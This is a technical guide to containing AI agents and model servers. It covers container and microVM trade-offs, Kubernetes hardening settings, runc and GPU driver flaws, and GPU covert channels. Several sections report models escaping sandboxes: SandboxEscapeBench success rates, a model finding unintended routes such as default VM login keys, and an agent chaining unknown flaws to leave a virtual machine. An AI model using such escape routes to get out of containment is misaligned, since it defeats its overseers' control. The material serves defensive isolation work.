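These percentages cannot be ranked against one another. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) recommends running benchmarks on identical hardware with equal, fixed processor and memory resources, and recording software versions. None of the published tests cited here does this for all five boundaries, so an operator who cares about a 20% difference has to measure it on their own workload.

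Stronger boundaries can also perform better under load. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-hungry program for 80 minutes and added a competing program every ten minutes. Under an ordinary container runtime, the first program slowed down as the others arrived, because they all waited for the same locks in the host kernel. Under Firecracker, it started slowly but didn't slow down further, because the guest already had its memory. This also matters for secrecy, because a program that can slow another down can signal to it through what Lampson called a covert channel.

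### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a joint project of Oxford and AISI that measures whether models can exploit flaws in a container. For each test, the testers create a virtual machine, put a file with a secret phrase on its disk and start a container inside the virtual machine. The model gets a command line in the container and succeeds if it returns the phrase. A successful model has left the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

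Of the 18 scenarios, four involve orchestration (the software that manages containers across machines), eight involve the container runtime and its settings, and six involve the host kernel. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two other experts broadly agreed with the ratings. The testers first ran nine models: three from Anthropic, four from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made five attempts per scenario, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Many attempts cost about one dollar.

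Newer models surpassed these results within two months, so the team tested four more models, this time with 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows success rates for two models from each round.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
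| 5 | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once. Some of the gain may come from its token budget, which was forty times larger, since success in the first round rose steadily with the number of tokens. The samples are also small. Level 4 has only two scenarios, and Mythos Preview's ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 11 to 60%. Marchand and colleagues report no success for Opus 4.5 at level 5 in their main text, but their full results give the 14% above.

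The type of weakness explains the escape rates better than the difficulty rating does. Eight scenarios depend only on bad settings or excessive privileges, such as a container with full administrator's rights. The other ten depend on a published software flaw. On average across the scenarios in each group, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview both escaped in about 98% of attempts against bad settings, but against software flaws GPT-5 escaped in 10% and Mythos Preview in 74%. An operator running GPT-5 in a container could mostly rely on correct settings, but with Mythos Preview a late kernel update is also a serious problem.

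The 84% may understate what Mythos Preview can do. In all 14 failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, apparently because the model's attack broke it. The testers counted these as failures, reasoning that in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent.

However, the testers planted a weakness in every container, told the model to escape and left monitoring off, so the scores don't measure how likely a patched, well-configured container is to fail. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains that the public scenarios use only known classes of weakness and that the institute keeps a private set for its own tests. The benchmark cannot show whether a model would find a new flaw, and it excludes attacks on the virtual machine.

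During development, models found four escape routes the designers hadn't intended. Two used the outer virtual machine's default login details to enter it over the network, so the designers turned off password logins and replaced the default keys. They made these mistakes even though they were building a sandbox specifically to hold escaping models, so other operators should expect to make similar ones.

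Marchand and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat plain Docker isolation as sufficient by default. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

### A model that left a virtual machine

In an August 2026 test, the bare minimum, an off-the-shelf virtual machine, did not contain an AI agent for long. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, to escape from the virtual machine and read a file on the host. The machine used QEMU and KVM on Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. The agent itself ran on the host and could do anything inside the virtual machine.

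The researcher counts three escapes, and updated the software after each of the first two:

1. With the host kernel not fully up to date, the agent built an attack on a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The attack froze the host and did not read the file. The researcher had no doubt that a revised version would have worked.
2. With Debian's latest kernel, the agent escaped through two flaws in the library that gives the virtual machine its network connection. The library's developers had fixed both, but Debian 12 still shipped the older version.
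3. With QEMU and the library rebuilt from the newest source code and unneeded features removed, the agent worked for roughly 12 hours and escaped again. It combined three flaws that nobody had known about with one that the kernel's developers had fixed but Debian had not.

The test produced two working escapes, since the first of the three results was a crash. In the third, the host still ran Debian's kernel, and a newer one would have removed at least one flaw the attack needed. The agent would then have needed another flaw, but it had already found several it didn't use. Because the agent started on the host, it had a way to cheat, and the researcher relied on checking the final attack for cheating. The evidence also comes from one researcher using one computer, and the report gives no count of failed runs.

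*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduces Trail of Bits' conclusion with the words "It won't work". That seems right for a general-purpose virtual machine and a model like this one, but it does not extend to every virtual machine. When the researcher ran the same agent against Firecracker, it froze the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it did not escape. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time. One failed attempt is weak evidence of safety, but it is consistent with Firecracker having less code than a general-purpose virtual machine.

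Trail of Bits recommends a minimal virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker, a system that receives updates quickly, a limit on how long an agent may run, and a fresh environment for each job. The time limit deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the third escape took about half a day and few coding jobs need that long.

### Airlock: the enforcer in a second protected machine

In these designs, the program that enforces the allow-list usually runs on the host, so an agent that takes over the host also takes over that program. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with confidential virtual machines, in which the processor and its firmware prevent even the host's kernel from reading or changing the guest's memory.

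Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and the supervisor that checks its requests in another, called the Airlock VM. The agent's machine has no disk or network card it can use on its own. When the agent's script opens a file, its machine's kernel writes the request into memory that only the two machines share. The Airlock VM compares the path with the operator's policy, then either opens the file and returns the data or refuses. Network connections take the same route. The agent receives false credentials, and the Airlock VM substitutes the real ones in requests to approved destinations.

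Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has complete control of its own machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be helping it. They claim four guarantees:

- The Airlock VM still applies the policy to every file and network request that passes through it.
- The agent cannot read the real credentials directly.
- The host cannot read or alter what passes between the two machines, or pose as either one.
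- The agent cannot change the log. If the Airlock VM itself falls later, the entries it has already sent to an outside ledger remain intact.

These guarantees depend on the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM. A flaw in the code that reads the agent's requests would defeat the first two. The design does not address physical attacks, attempts to make the system unavailable, or misuse of a remote service that the policy permits. Some covert channels remain, such as the timing of requests, which the host can observe. An agent that took over the host might also find a network connection there, though it would not have the credentials.

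Airlock is a prototype that uses a feature of Arm processors no commercial chip offered when Abdollahi and colleagues tested it, so they imitated the feature on a small development board. They ran an agent on 12 tasks, six times each. With Airlock, the average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, or 7% longer. Most of the task time was spent waiting for the model, and the part spent on the local machine rose by 33%. Data transfer rates between the agent and supervisor fell by 51 to 70%. Most file operations slowed by at most 14%, but programs that save each small write to disk before continuing waited 2.5 times as long. Logging to the outside ledger added another 4% to the average task time.

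The baseline in these tests was a single confidential virtual machine with everything inside it, so the 7% is the overhead of splitting one protected machine into two. An operator who now uses ordinary containers would also add the overhead of the virtual machine itself.

### Choosing for the three workloads

The evidence supports a rule with three cases. A hardened container is enough if the workload runs only software the operator has chosen and nothing else of value shares the kernel. If the workload runs code that nobody has reviewed, or shares a machine with other people's data, it needs a microVM, or gVisor where the machine cannot run virtual machines. If the workload's purpose is to find and exploit flaws, it needs its own physical machine. In every case, the operator should also apply the weaker restrictions inside the stronger boundary, since they add little overhead and make an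 attack harder.

The model server runs software that its operator chose, but it handles requests from strangers. If nothing else runs on the machine, a hardened container is reasonable, because an intruder who takes over the model server already has the weights and the users' requests, and would gain little more by taking over the kernel too. If several customers' model servers share the hardware, each needs its own virtual machine. Start-up time hardly matters for a job that runs for weeks, but the need for GPU access may limit the options.

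The coding agent runs unreviewed code on a laptop that holds many keys, so the operator should run it in a microVM, starting one for each session and not one for each command. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 2.4 seconds per start, the slowest figure above, starting a microVM for each of thirty commands would add 72 seconds to every minute of work. A single start takes about 0.25% of a 15.5-minute session, the median life of a microVM at DeepSeek. Sandlock or Landlock can then restrict individual commands inside the microVM, adding a few milliseconds to each. With a model as capable as GPT 5.6-Cyber, it would be safer to move the whole session to a remote machine that holds no keys.

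The hacking test gets its own physical machine, with a microVM for each run and nothing on the disk that the testers would mind losing. They should expect the agent to crash the host, as it did at Trail of Bits, and should rebuild the machine after each series of runs. The model server, which answers the agent's requests throughout the test, has to be on different hardware. Otherwise, an agent that escaped the microVM would be on the same host as the weights.

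## Hardening a container setting by setting

A microVM protects the host from the coding agent's script, and a container inside the microVM protects the agent's own tools, files and credentials. Without a microVM, the container must also protect the host. The container's settings matter a great deal. In SandboxEscapeBench, even GPT-5 almost always escaped from a badly configured container.

The usual base document is Special Publication 800-190, the *Application Container Security Guide*, which NIST (2017) released in September 2017. NIST's publication history shows no revision since. Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide* lists the NIST guide's countermeasures, starting with those for container images (vulnerabilities, bad settings, malware, plaintext passwords, untrusted sources), the registries that distribute images, and the software that manages containers across machines.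 These categories still apply, but an operator needs newer documents for exact settings. The most useful is Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*, last revised in August 2025. Kubernetes is open-source software that starts and manages containers on a group of machines, called a cluster.

The configuration in this section runs one coding task on such a cluster. Kubernetes starts containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network namespace. This pod needs only one container. If the operator adds no settings, the agent's script usually runs as root, the administrator account. The script can change any file in its copy of the image, use as much memory as the machine has, and make system calls without a filter. Kubernetes also puts a credential for the cluster in the container.

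### The account and its privileges

`runAsUser: 1000` starts the container's processes under an ordinary account, and `runAsNonRoot: true` prevents Kubernetes from starting the container as root. The script then can't replace system programs or read files reserved for root. It also can't install system packages, so the image has to include the compilers and libraries that the tests need. Python and Node packages can still be installed, because their installers can write to a folder the agent owns.

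`hostUsers: false` gives the pod its own user namespace, so even root in the container is an unprivileged account outside it. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* explains that no two pods on a machine get the same range of account numbers. A process that escapes from one pod therefore doesn't own another pod's files. Kubernetes (2026) declared the feature generally available in version 1.36, in April. Images need no changes, because the kernel translates file ownership when it mounts the files, without changing the owners recorded on disk.

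*User namespaces graduated stable in Kubernetes 1.36* lists what stops working:

- Pods cannot use storage shared over NFS, a common network file system, because NFS doesn't support the translation.
- Two pods that share a volume see each other's files as belonging to unknown accounts.
- Programs that need power over the host, for example to load kernel modules, lose it.

A coding agent that starts with an empty workspace and returns a patch needs none of these. According to the same post, Kubernetes relaxes its non-root rule for pods with a user namespace. A non-root account is still worth keeping, because root in the container owns the image's files and could alter them if somebody forgot the read-only setting.

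Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities. Separate capabilities let a process change network settings, mount file systems, and change a file's owner. `drop: ["ALL"]` removes them all. A process running under an ordinary account normally has none, but without this setting it could gain some by running a program file that grants them. With the setting on, capturing packets and changing file ownership fail, and in some images so does `ping`.

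`allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` also stops a script from gaining privileges through programs such as `sudo`. These programs have the setuid bit set, which makes them run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. With this setting, the kernel ignores that bit for the script and every process it starts. Set-up scripts that call `sudo` will fail, so their maintainers have to move those steps into the image.

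### Two filters in the kernel

A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at every system call to permit or refuse it, based on the call's number and numeric arguments. Permitting fewer calls reduces the amount of kernel code in which the script could find a flaw. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports that Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, a small share of the total. Kubernetes applies no filter unless the pod or the machine's settings request one, as `type: RuntimeDefault` does.

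The default filter breaks some performance profilers. It also breaks browser tests in many projects, because Chromium builds its own sandbox and needs system calls that the filter blocks. An operator can write a stricter filter by recording which calls a program makes and permitting only those. This works well for a model server, which runs the same program for weeks, but poorly for a coding agent, because nobody knows in advance which programs its tests will start, and a blocked call often produces a baffling error message.

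Seccomp can't filter system calls by file name, because the filter receives only the memory address where the name is stored. AppArmor and SELinux can control access to particular files. Both are forms of mandatory access control, in which an administrator loads rules into the kernel that a process cannot relax, even for its own files. AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses, mostly identifies files by path. SELinux, which Red Hat's systems use, compares a label on the process with a label on the file. If a script in a container reached the host's folders, it would still carry a container's label, and SELinux would deny it access to most files there.

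The default rules block writes to sensitive kernel files and most attempts to mount a file system, so programs that mount archives or remote folders stop working. On SELinux systems, a folder shared from the host is often unreadable until someone relabels it.

### Files, limits and the image

`readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` stops the script from changing anything that came with the image. Without it, a hostile library could replace `git` with an altered copy that the agent would later run. The agent can write to two folders, `/workspace` and `/tmp`. Some programs write caches to the home folder, so the configuration places it in `/workspace`.

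Anthropic's example also forbids running program files from the writable folders. A coding agent can't work under this rule, because it compiles and tests programs in the workspace. The rule also doesn't stop Python from reading a script in one of these folders and running it.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block an agent from changing its own configuration files, including those in the project workspace. These files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, and a malicious one in a repository affects everyone who clones it. Since the agent here returns a patch, the program that collects it can reject changes to those files. Protecting them during the session as well requires a read-only mount over each file.

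The project itself may contain secrets. According to Anthropic, the usual ones are `.env` files, saved Git passwords, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and private keys. A read-only mount doesn't protect them, because an attacker only needs to read a secret to steal it. The operator should leave them out of the agent's copy of the project.

Limits on processor time, memory, processes and disk contain a runaway test, but their values must fit the job. Anthropic's example allows 2 processors, 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a Kubernetes sandbox 1 processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of disk. Both sets of limits are tight for compiling a large project. The process limit causes the most puzzling failures, because Linux counts every thread towards it, and a parallel build or a Java test suite can easily start more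 than 100.

Two of these limits might not work as an operator expects in Kubernetes. The process limit is set in the node's configuration (`podPidsLimit`), not in the pod's. Kubernetes checks disk use at intervals and evicts a pod that has exceeded its limit, so a pod that writes quickly can overshoot the limit before it is evicted.

An image name usually ends in a tag such as `latest`, and whoever controls the registry can later point that tag at different contents. A hash identifies the exact contents, since any change to the image would produce a different hash. Pinning the image to a hash prevents silent replacement, but it doesn't fix problems already in the image. It also keeps out security fixes until somebody changes the hash, so pinning needs scheduled rebuilds. The image should contain only what the tests need. For a coding agent, that still includes compilers and a shell, so even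 a minimal image won't be very small.

Each task gets a new container. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes collect credentials, source code and tools from earlier jobs, all of which an intruder could use. New containers download the same packages repeatedly, but a package proxy with a cache can reduce these downloads. If start-up time is the bigger concern, an operator can use Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project that keeps a pool of sandboxes started in advance, according to Podala Narasimha.

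### The finished configuration

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  generateName: agent-task-
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  restartPolicy: Never
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 3600
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  enableServiceLinks: false
  hostUsers: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 1000
    runAsGroup: 1000
    fsGroup: 1000
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
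    appArmorProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example.internal/coding-agent@sha256:<64 digits>
    env:
    - name: HOME
      value: /workspace
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    resources:
      requests:
        cpu: "1"
        memory: 2Gi
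        ephemeral-storage: 6Gi
      limits:
        cpu: "2"
        memory: 4Gi
        ephemeral-storage: 6Gi
    volumeMounts:
    - name: workspace
      mountPath: /workspace
    - name: tmp
      mountPath: /tmp
  volumes:
  - name: workspace
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 4Gi
  - name: tmp
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 1Gi
```

`restartPolicy: Never` prevents a container from restarting in the same pod, where it would find the old workspace. `activeDeadlineSeconds` ends the task after an hour. `enableServiceLinks: false` removes most of the environment variables in which Kubernetes lists the addresses of internal services. On machines with SELinux, the operator deletes the two AppArmor lines, and the container runtime assigns the SELinux label automatically.

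The pod contains no network rules, since Kubernetes keeps those in a separate object. Until the operator adds some, the agent can usually connect anywhere.

The operator adds a `runtimeClassName` line to run the pod in a Kata microVM or under gVisor. This setting needs to be tested together with `hostUsers: false`, because user namespaces depend on support in the runtime; runc, the usual runtime, supports them from version 1.2. If the chosen runtime rejects `hostUsers: false`, removing that line weakens isolation less than it would in an ordinary container, because the script no longer makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel.

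Podala Narasimha's sandbox has nearly the same settings but uses gVisor instead of a user namespace. The paper describing it reports no measurements, and none of the guidance cited here measures how much each setting contributes. The case for these settings rests on how the kernel works and on individual flaws they would have blocked.

A setting in a configuration file may not take effect. For example, an older cluster may ignore a field it doesn't recognise. The checks below run inside the container unless the table lists another location.

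| Setting | Docker option | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | `--user 1000:1000` | `id -u` | `1000` |
| User namespace | `--userns-remap`, set on the engine | `cat /proc/self/uid_map` | The second number is not 0 |
| No capabilities | `--cap-drop ALL` | `grep CapBnd /proc/self/status` | Only zeros |
| No gain of privileges | `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | `grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status` | `1` |
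| System-call filter | On by default | `grep Seccomp: /proc/self/status` | `2` |
| AppArmor or SELinux | On by default where the host has it | `cat /proc/self/attr/current` | A profile in "enforce" mode, or a label with `container_t` |
| Read-only files | `--read-only` | `touch /probe` | "Read-only file system" |
| Memory limit | `--memory 4g` | `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max` | A number, not `max` |
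| Process limit | `--pids-limit` | `pids.max` for the pod's control group, on the host | A number, not `max` |
| Disk limit | Size option on each `--tmpfs` | Write past the limit in a test pod | Kubernetes removes the pod |
| Pinned image | Hash in the image name | `imageID` in the pod's status | The same hash |
| No cluster credential | Not applicable | `ls /var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io` | "No such file or directory" |
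| Fresh container | `--rm` | Leave a file, then start the next task | The file is gone |

Three of these results are easy to misread. An ordinary account shows no active capabilities even if the operator forgot to drop them, so the operator has to check `CapBnd`, the set that a process could still gain. A `2` for seccomp shows that some filter is loaded, but not which one. If `touch` fails with "Permission denied", the file system is still writable and the write failed only because the account lacked permission. These checks also assume that the image is trustworthy. A malicious image could include a fake `cat`, so if the image's origin is doubtful, the operator should read the process's entries under `/proc` from the host.

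### Settings that cancel the rest

Five kinds of access undo most of this hardening. They appear in real systems because there is a plausible reason to grant each one.

- **Privileged mode** restores every capability, switches off the seccomp and AppArmor filters and opens the host's devices. People often turn it on to make an error go away.
- **The container engine's control socket** is the file through which programs give Docker commands. Docker normally runs as root and starts whatever a client requests, so a script with access to the socket can request a new container without any restrictions. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because the script can still connect to it. Agents that build container images are the usual reason for sharing it, and a separate build service is a safer way to meet that need.
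- **The host's network** puts the script in the same network namespace as the host. It can then reach services that accept connections only from the machine itself, and rules written for the pod may no longer apply.
- **Host folders** expose whatever they contain. Anthropic warns in particular against sharing the folders that hold login keys and cloud credentials. A writable host folder is worse, since the script could plant a file that the host later runs.
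- **A cluster credential** lets the script give orders to Kubernetes. How bad that is depends on the credential's permissions. If they include creating pods, the script can ask for a privileged one. Podala Narasimha also excludes reading secrets, issuing tokens and running commands in other pods, because each is a direct way to gain more privileges.

User namespaces also guard against one of these mistakes, because Kubernetes by default rejects a pod configured with both a user namespace and the host's network, according to *KEP-5607*.

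The best recent evidence on how often agent systems have such excess access comes from the two penetration tests that Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran in 2025 and published in 2026. Both products let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and open outbound connections. The chatbot tool's container had little system-call filtering and could access sensitive host resources. It also contained certificates and environment variables that pointed to internal services.

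The tests show that formal reviews at a large company can miss all of these faults. Two out of two is weak evidence of the true share, though, because the products were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share as low as 16%.

The bug-fixing product's developers permitted only certain commands and banned dangerous options. The testers got past this because some of the permitted commands can start other programs. Dropping a capability or making the file system read-only would still have restricted those programs, because the kernel enforces these settings on every process in the container.

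Pirch and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Only NemoClaw ran the whole agent in a sandbox. All four enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles untrusted input, so an intruder who took over that code could also bypass the rules.

### Making the cluster refuse bad containers

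Nobody can check every pod by hand. Kubernetes has an admission stage, at which it examines each request to create a pod and can reject it before anything starts. The operator chooses one of three standards for each Kubernetes namespace (a named group of objects in the cluster, unrelated to the Linux namespaces above). Kubernetes defines them as follows:

- Privileged has no restrictions.
- Baseline bans privileged mode, host folders and the host's network, process list and inter-process messages. It limits which capabilities a container may add to a list of thirteen.
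- Restricted adds requirements: a non-root account, no gain of privileges, an explicit seccomp filter and no capabilities except, if needed, one for using low-numbered network ports.

A label on the namespace turns on the standard:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: agent-sandboxes
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.36
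```

Existing workloads may not pass Restricted at first. Snyk's *Understanding Kubernetes Pod Security Standards* shows how to enforce Baseline while recording which pods would fail Restricted, so teams can fix them before switching. Teams can also repair pods automatically. Kyverno's *Apply PSS Restricted Profile* fills in all the fields that Restricted requires, though it does not remove forbidden volumes. For an agent's namespace, rejecting noncompliant pods seems better, because a developer who gets an error learns the rule, while a silently altered pod may fail later for no visible reason.

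Restricted covers less than its name suggests. It doesn't require a read-only file system, a user namespace, resource limits or a pinned image, and it permits volumes that contain secrets or a cluster credential. It never mentions the engine's control socket, although the ban on host folders normally keeps that out. It also can't tell whether a pod runs in a microVM, since Kubernetes has no standard definition of a sandboxed pod. A second policy can fill most of these gaps:

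```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-sandbox-extras
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: "has(object.spec.hostUsers) && !object.spec.hostUsers"
    message: "set hostUsers to false"
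  - expression: "!has(object.spec.initContainers)"
    message: "agent pods may not have init containers"
  - expression: "object.spec.containers.all(c, c.image.contains('@sha256:'))"
    message: "pin the image by its hash"
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c, has(c.securityContext) &&
      has(c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem) &&
      c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem)
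    message: "make the root file system read-only"
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c, has(c.resources) &&
      has(c.resources.limits) && 'memory' in c.resources.limits)
    message: "set a memory limit"
  - expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.volumes) ||
      object.spec.volumes.all(v, has(v.emptyDir))
    message: "only empty temporary volumes are allowed"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
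kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-sandbox-extras
spec:
  policyName: agent-sandbox-extras
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agent-sandboxes
```

The last rule in the policy, which restricts volumes, has the broadest effect. Kubernetes delivers its automatic cluster credential as a volume and adds that volume before it evaluates the policy, so a pod that doesn't opt out of the credential fails the check. The rule also blocks stored secrets and any disk that would outlive the task.

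To test both controls, the operator submits the finished pod, which the cluster should accept, and then submits copies that each have one setting removed or weakened, which the cluster should refuse. Anyone who can edit the namespace's labels or the policy can turn the checks off, so the agent's credentials, if it has any, must not include permission to edit either, and neither should those of the developers who use it.

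### The runc flaws of November 2025

Docker and Kubernetes usually use runc to mount each container's files and apply its AppArmor or SELinux label. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 5 November 2025) disclosed three flaws that let a hostile container take over the host.

The three vulnerabilities share a class of weakness in which someone replaces what is at a file path after a program has chosen that path, but before or while the program uses it. OSV's *CVE-2025-52881* classifies one of the three as a race condition that leads a program to follow a planted link. Because runc runs with root privileges, the link could redirect runc's actions to files that control the host's kernel.

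Two of the flaws affected every known version of runc, and the third affected versions back to a pre-release of 1.0. To exploit them, an attacker needed a container with specially arranged mounts. The flaws therefore did not expose operators who ran only images from trusted sources, but they did expose those who ran untrusted images and services that built images from untrusted instructions. A shared build server that accepts instructions written by a coding agent would be one such service.

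Sarai assessed which settings would have helped:

| What runc mishandled | User namespace or non-root account | Default AppArmor profile | Default SELinux policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel files it should hide | Blocks the attack | Blocks it, unless combined with the third flaw | No help |
| The container's console | Blocks the attack | No help | Should block it, unless combined with the third flaw |
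| Its own writes of labels and kernel settings | Not listed as a remedy | No help | No help |

The third flaw could prevent runc from applying the AppArmor or SELinux label, removing a layer meant to stop attacks that used the other two. Counting layers can therefore mislead, because several may depend on the same program. User namespaces and non-root accounts gave better protection because they rely on the kernel's ordinary file permissions.

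For the third flaw, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root privileges, which blocks most of the unintended writes. The pod above doesn't do that, because `hostUsers: false` changes the accounts inside the container while runc still normally starts as root. The pinned image and the lack of access to the engine would have kept the agent from arranging the mounts the attack needed. But if an intruder had altered the image before somebody pinned it, only a new version of runc would have removed the flaw.

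Patching alone would have failed too. On 4 November, a machine with every public update installed still had all three flaws. The third bypassed a 2019 fix that the maintainers knew was incomplete and were already working to replace. User namespaces gave operators some protection before fixes for the three flaws were available.

The fix took more than 20 patches and was released in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The maintainers no longer support version 1.1 and earlier, so their users had to move to a newer series. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, did not count theirs as security bugs because they already regard any container without a user namespace as insecure.

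Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* reports that its first update caused regressions and required a second. This is a reason to try an update on a few machines first, but not to wait for weeks. Red Hat and AWS published separate advisories, according to SecurityWeek. Distributions often add a fix without adopting the new version number, so an operator should check the distributor's advisory as well as the output of `runc --version`.

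## Graphics processors, model files and model servers

The pod configured above runs its tests on an ordinary processor. A model server usually also needs a graphics processor (GPU), which does the parallel arithmetic a model requires, and it loads weights that often come from strangers. The GPU and the weights can each give hostile code a route to the host that the container settings do little to block.

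### How a container gets a GPU

Linux presents a GPU to programs as a few device files. gVisor's *GPU Support* names the ones it exposes to a sandbox: `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` and a numbered file for each card. In an ordinary container, the program reaches the card in four steps:

1. As the container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a helper that runs as root on the host, adds the device files and the driver's libraries to the container.
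2. The program calls a library of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs.
3. The library sends commands to the driver through `ioctl`, a system call that carries a command number and usually the address of a data structure.
4. The driver, which is part of the host's kernel, reserves memory on the card and sets up a queue. The program can then submit calculations through the queue without a system call for each one.

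A flaw in how the driver handles one of these commands can give the container control of the host. Running the container as a non-root user doesn't help much, since ordinary users can normally use the GPU. A seccomp filter can block a command by its number but can't inspect the data structure, where the malformed values would be.

Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 98 vulnerabilities in its display driver on 30 September 2026 and rated 63 of them high severity. The count covers both Windows and Linux, so fewer affected a Linux host, but updating the driver once a year is still too slow.

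### Four ways to share or assign the card

| Arrangement | What it protects | What stays exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with an ordinary container | Files and processes, as in any container | The driver in the host's kernel | Very little |
| Container under gVisor | Most of the host's kernel, and driver commands off gVisor's list | Driver commands on the list | Limited choice of cards and driver versions |
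| Whole card assigned to a virtual machine | The host's kernel, if the driver has a flaw | The hypervisor and the card's firmware | One card per virtual machine |
| Card partitioned in hardware | Each tenant's share of the card's memory | Some shared circuits, and the driver if tenants use containers | Fixed slices, on certain cards only |

gVisor can't imitate a GPU, so it copies each permitted command out of the sandbox and passes it to the host's driver. Its developers chose the permitted commands by running many GPU programs and noting what they needed. gVisor says plainly that it is much less effective against flaws in the driver than against flaws in the rest of the kernel, and that it doesn't validate the memory areas the card reads and writes.

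gVisor's documentation describes the overhead as negligible for programs limited by the GPU but gives no measurements. Compatibility is a bigger problem. Each gVisor release supports only certain exact driver versions, so an operator may have to wait for gVisor to support an urgent driver update before installing it. gVisor also doesn't expose the device files that hardware partitions need.

Assigning the whole card to a virtual machine moves the driver into the guest's kernel. On Linux, according to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, the host detaches its own driver from the card, and the sandboxed workload operates the hardware directly. A circuit called the IOMMU restricts the card to the guest's memory. If the workload exploits the driver, it gains control of only the guest's kernel.

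While a guest virtual machine has direct access to a graphics card, nothing else can use the card. The host must also keep the guest's memory in place because the card may access it at any time, so the operator can't pack guests as densely as DeepSeek does. Firecracker's designers left out this kind of device access to keep the program small, so operators usually need a larger virtual machine monitor such as QEMU. Docker still calls its version of direct access experimental.

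NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a graphics card, but they all communicate with the same manager on the host. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a memory error in this manager, CVE-2025-23284, that a malicious virtual machine could trigger. NVIDIA's September 2026 disclosures included a critical flaw in the same software.

### What hardware partitions leak

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one card into instances. Each has its own memory controllers, cache banks and paths through the memory system, as *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) explains. The separation isn't complete. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites an attack in which two instances communicated through a shared cache of address translations.

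*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes another leak on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each area of the CPU's memory, and a driver moves heavily used areas closer to the GPU. All MIG instances share the counters and the driver, so a program in one instance can affect or observe the timing in another.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits a second between instances, with 1.5% errors. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes a fraction of a second, while a gigabyte of weights takes about eleven days. The method requires a cooperating program on each side. A program spying without a partner could only identify which of several language models a neighbour was running, with around 90% accuracy, and estimate the number of tokens processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

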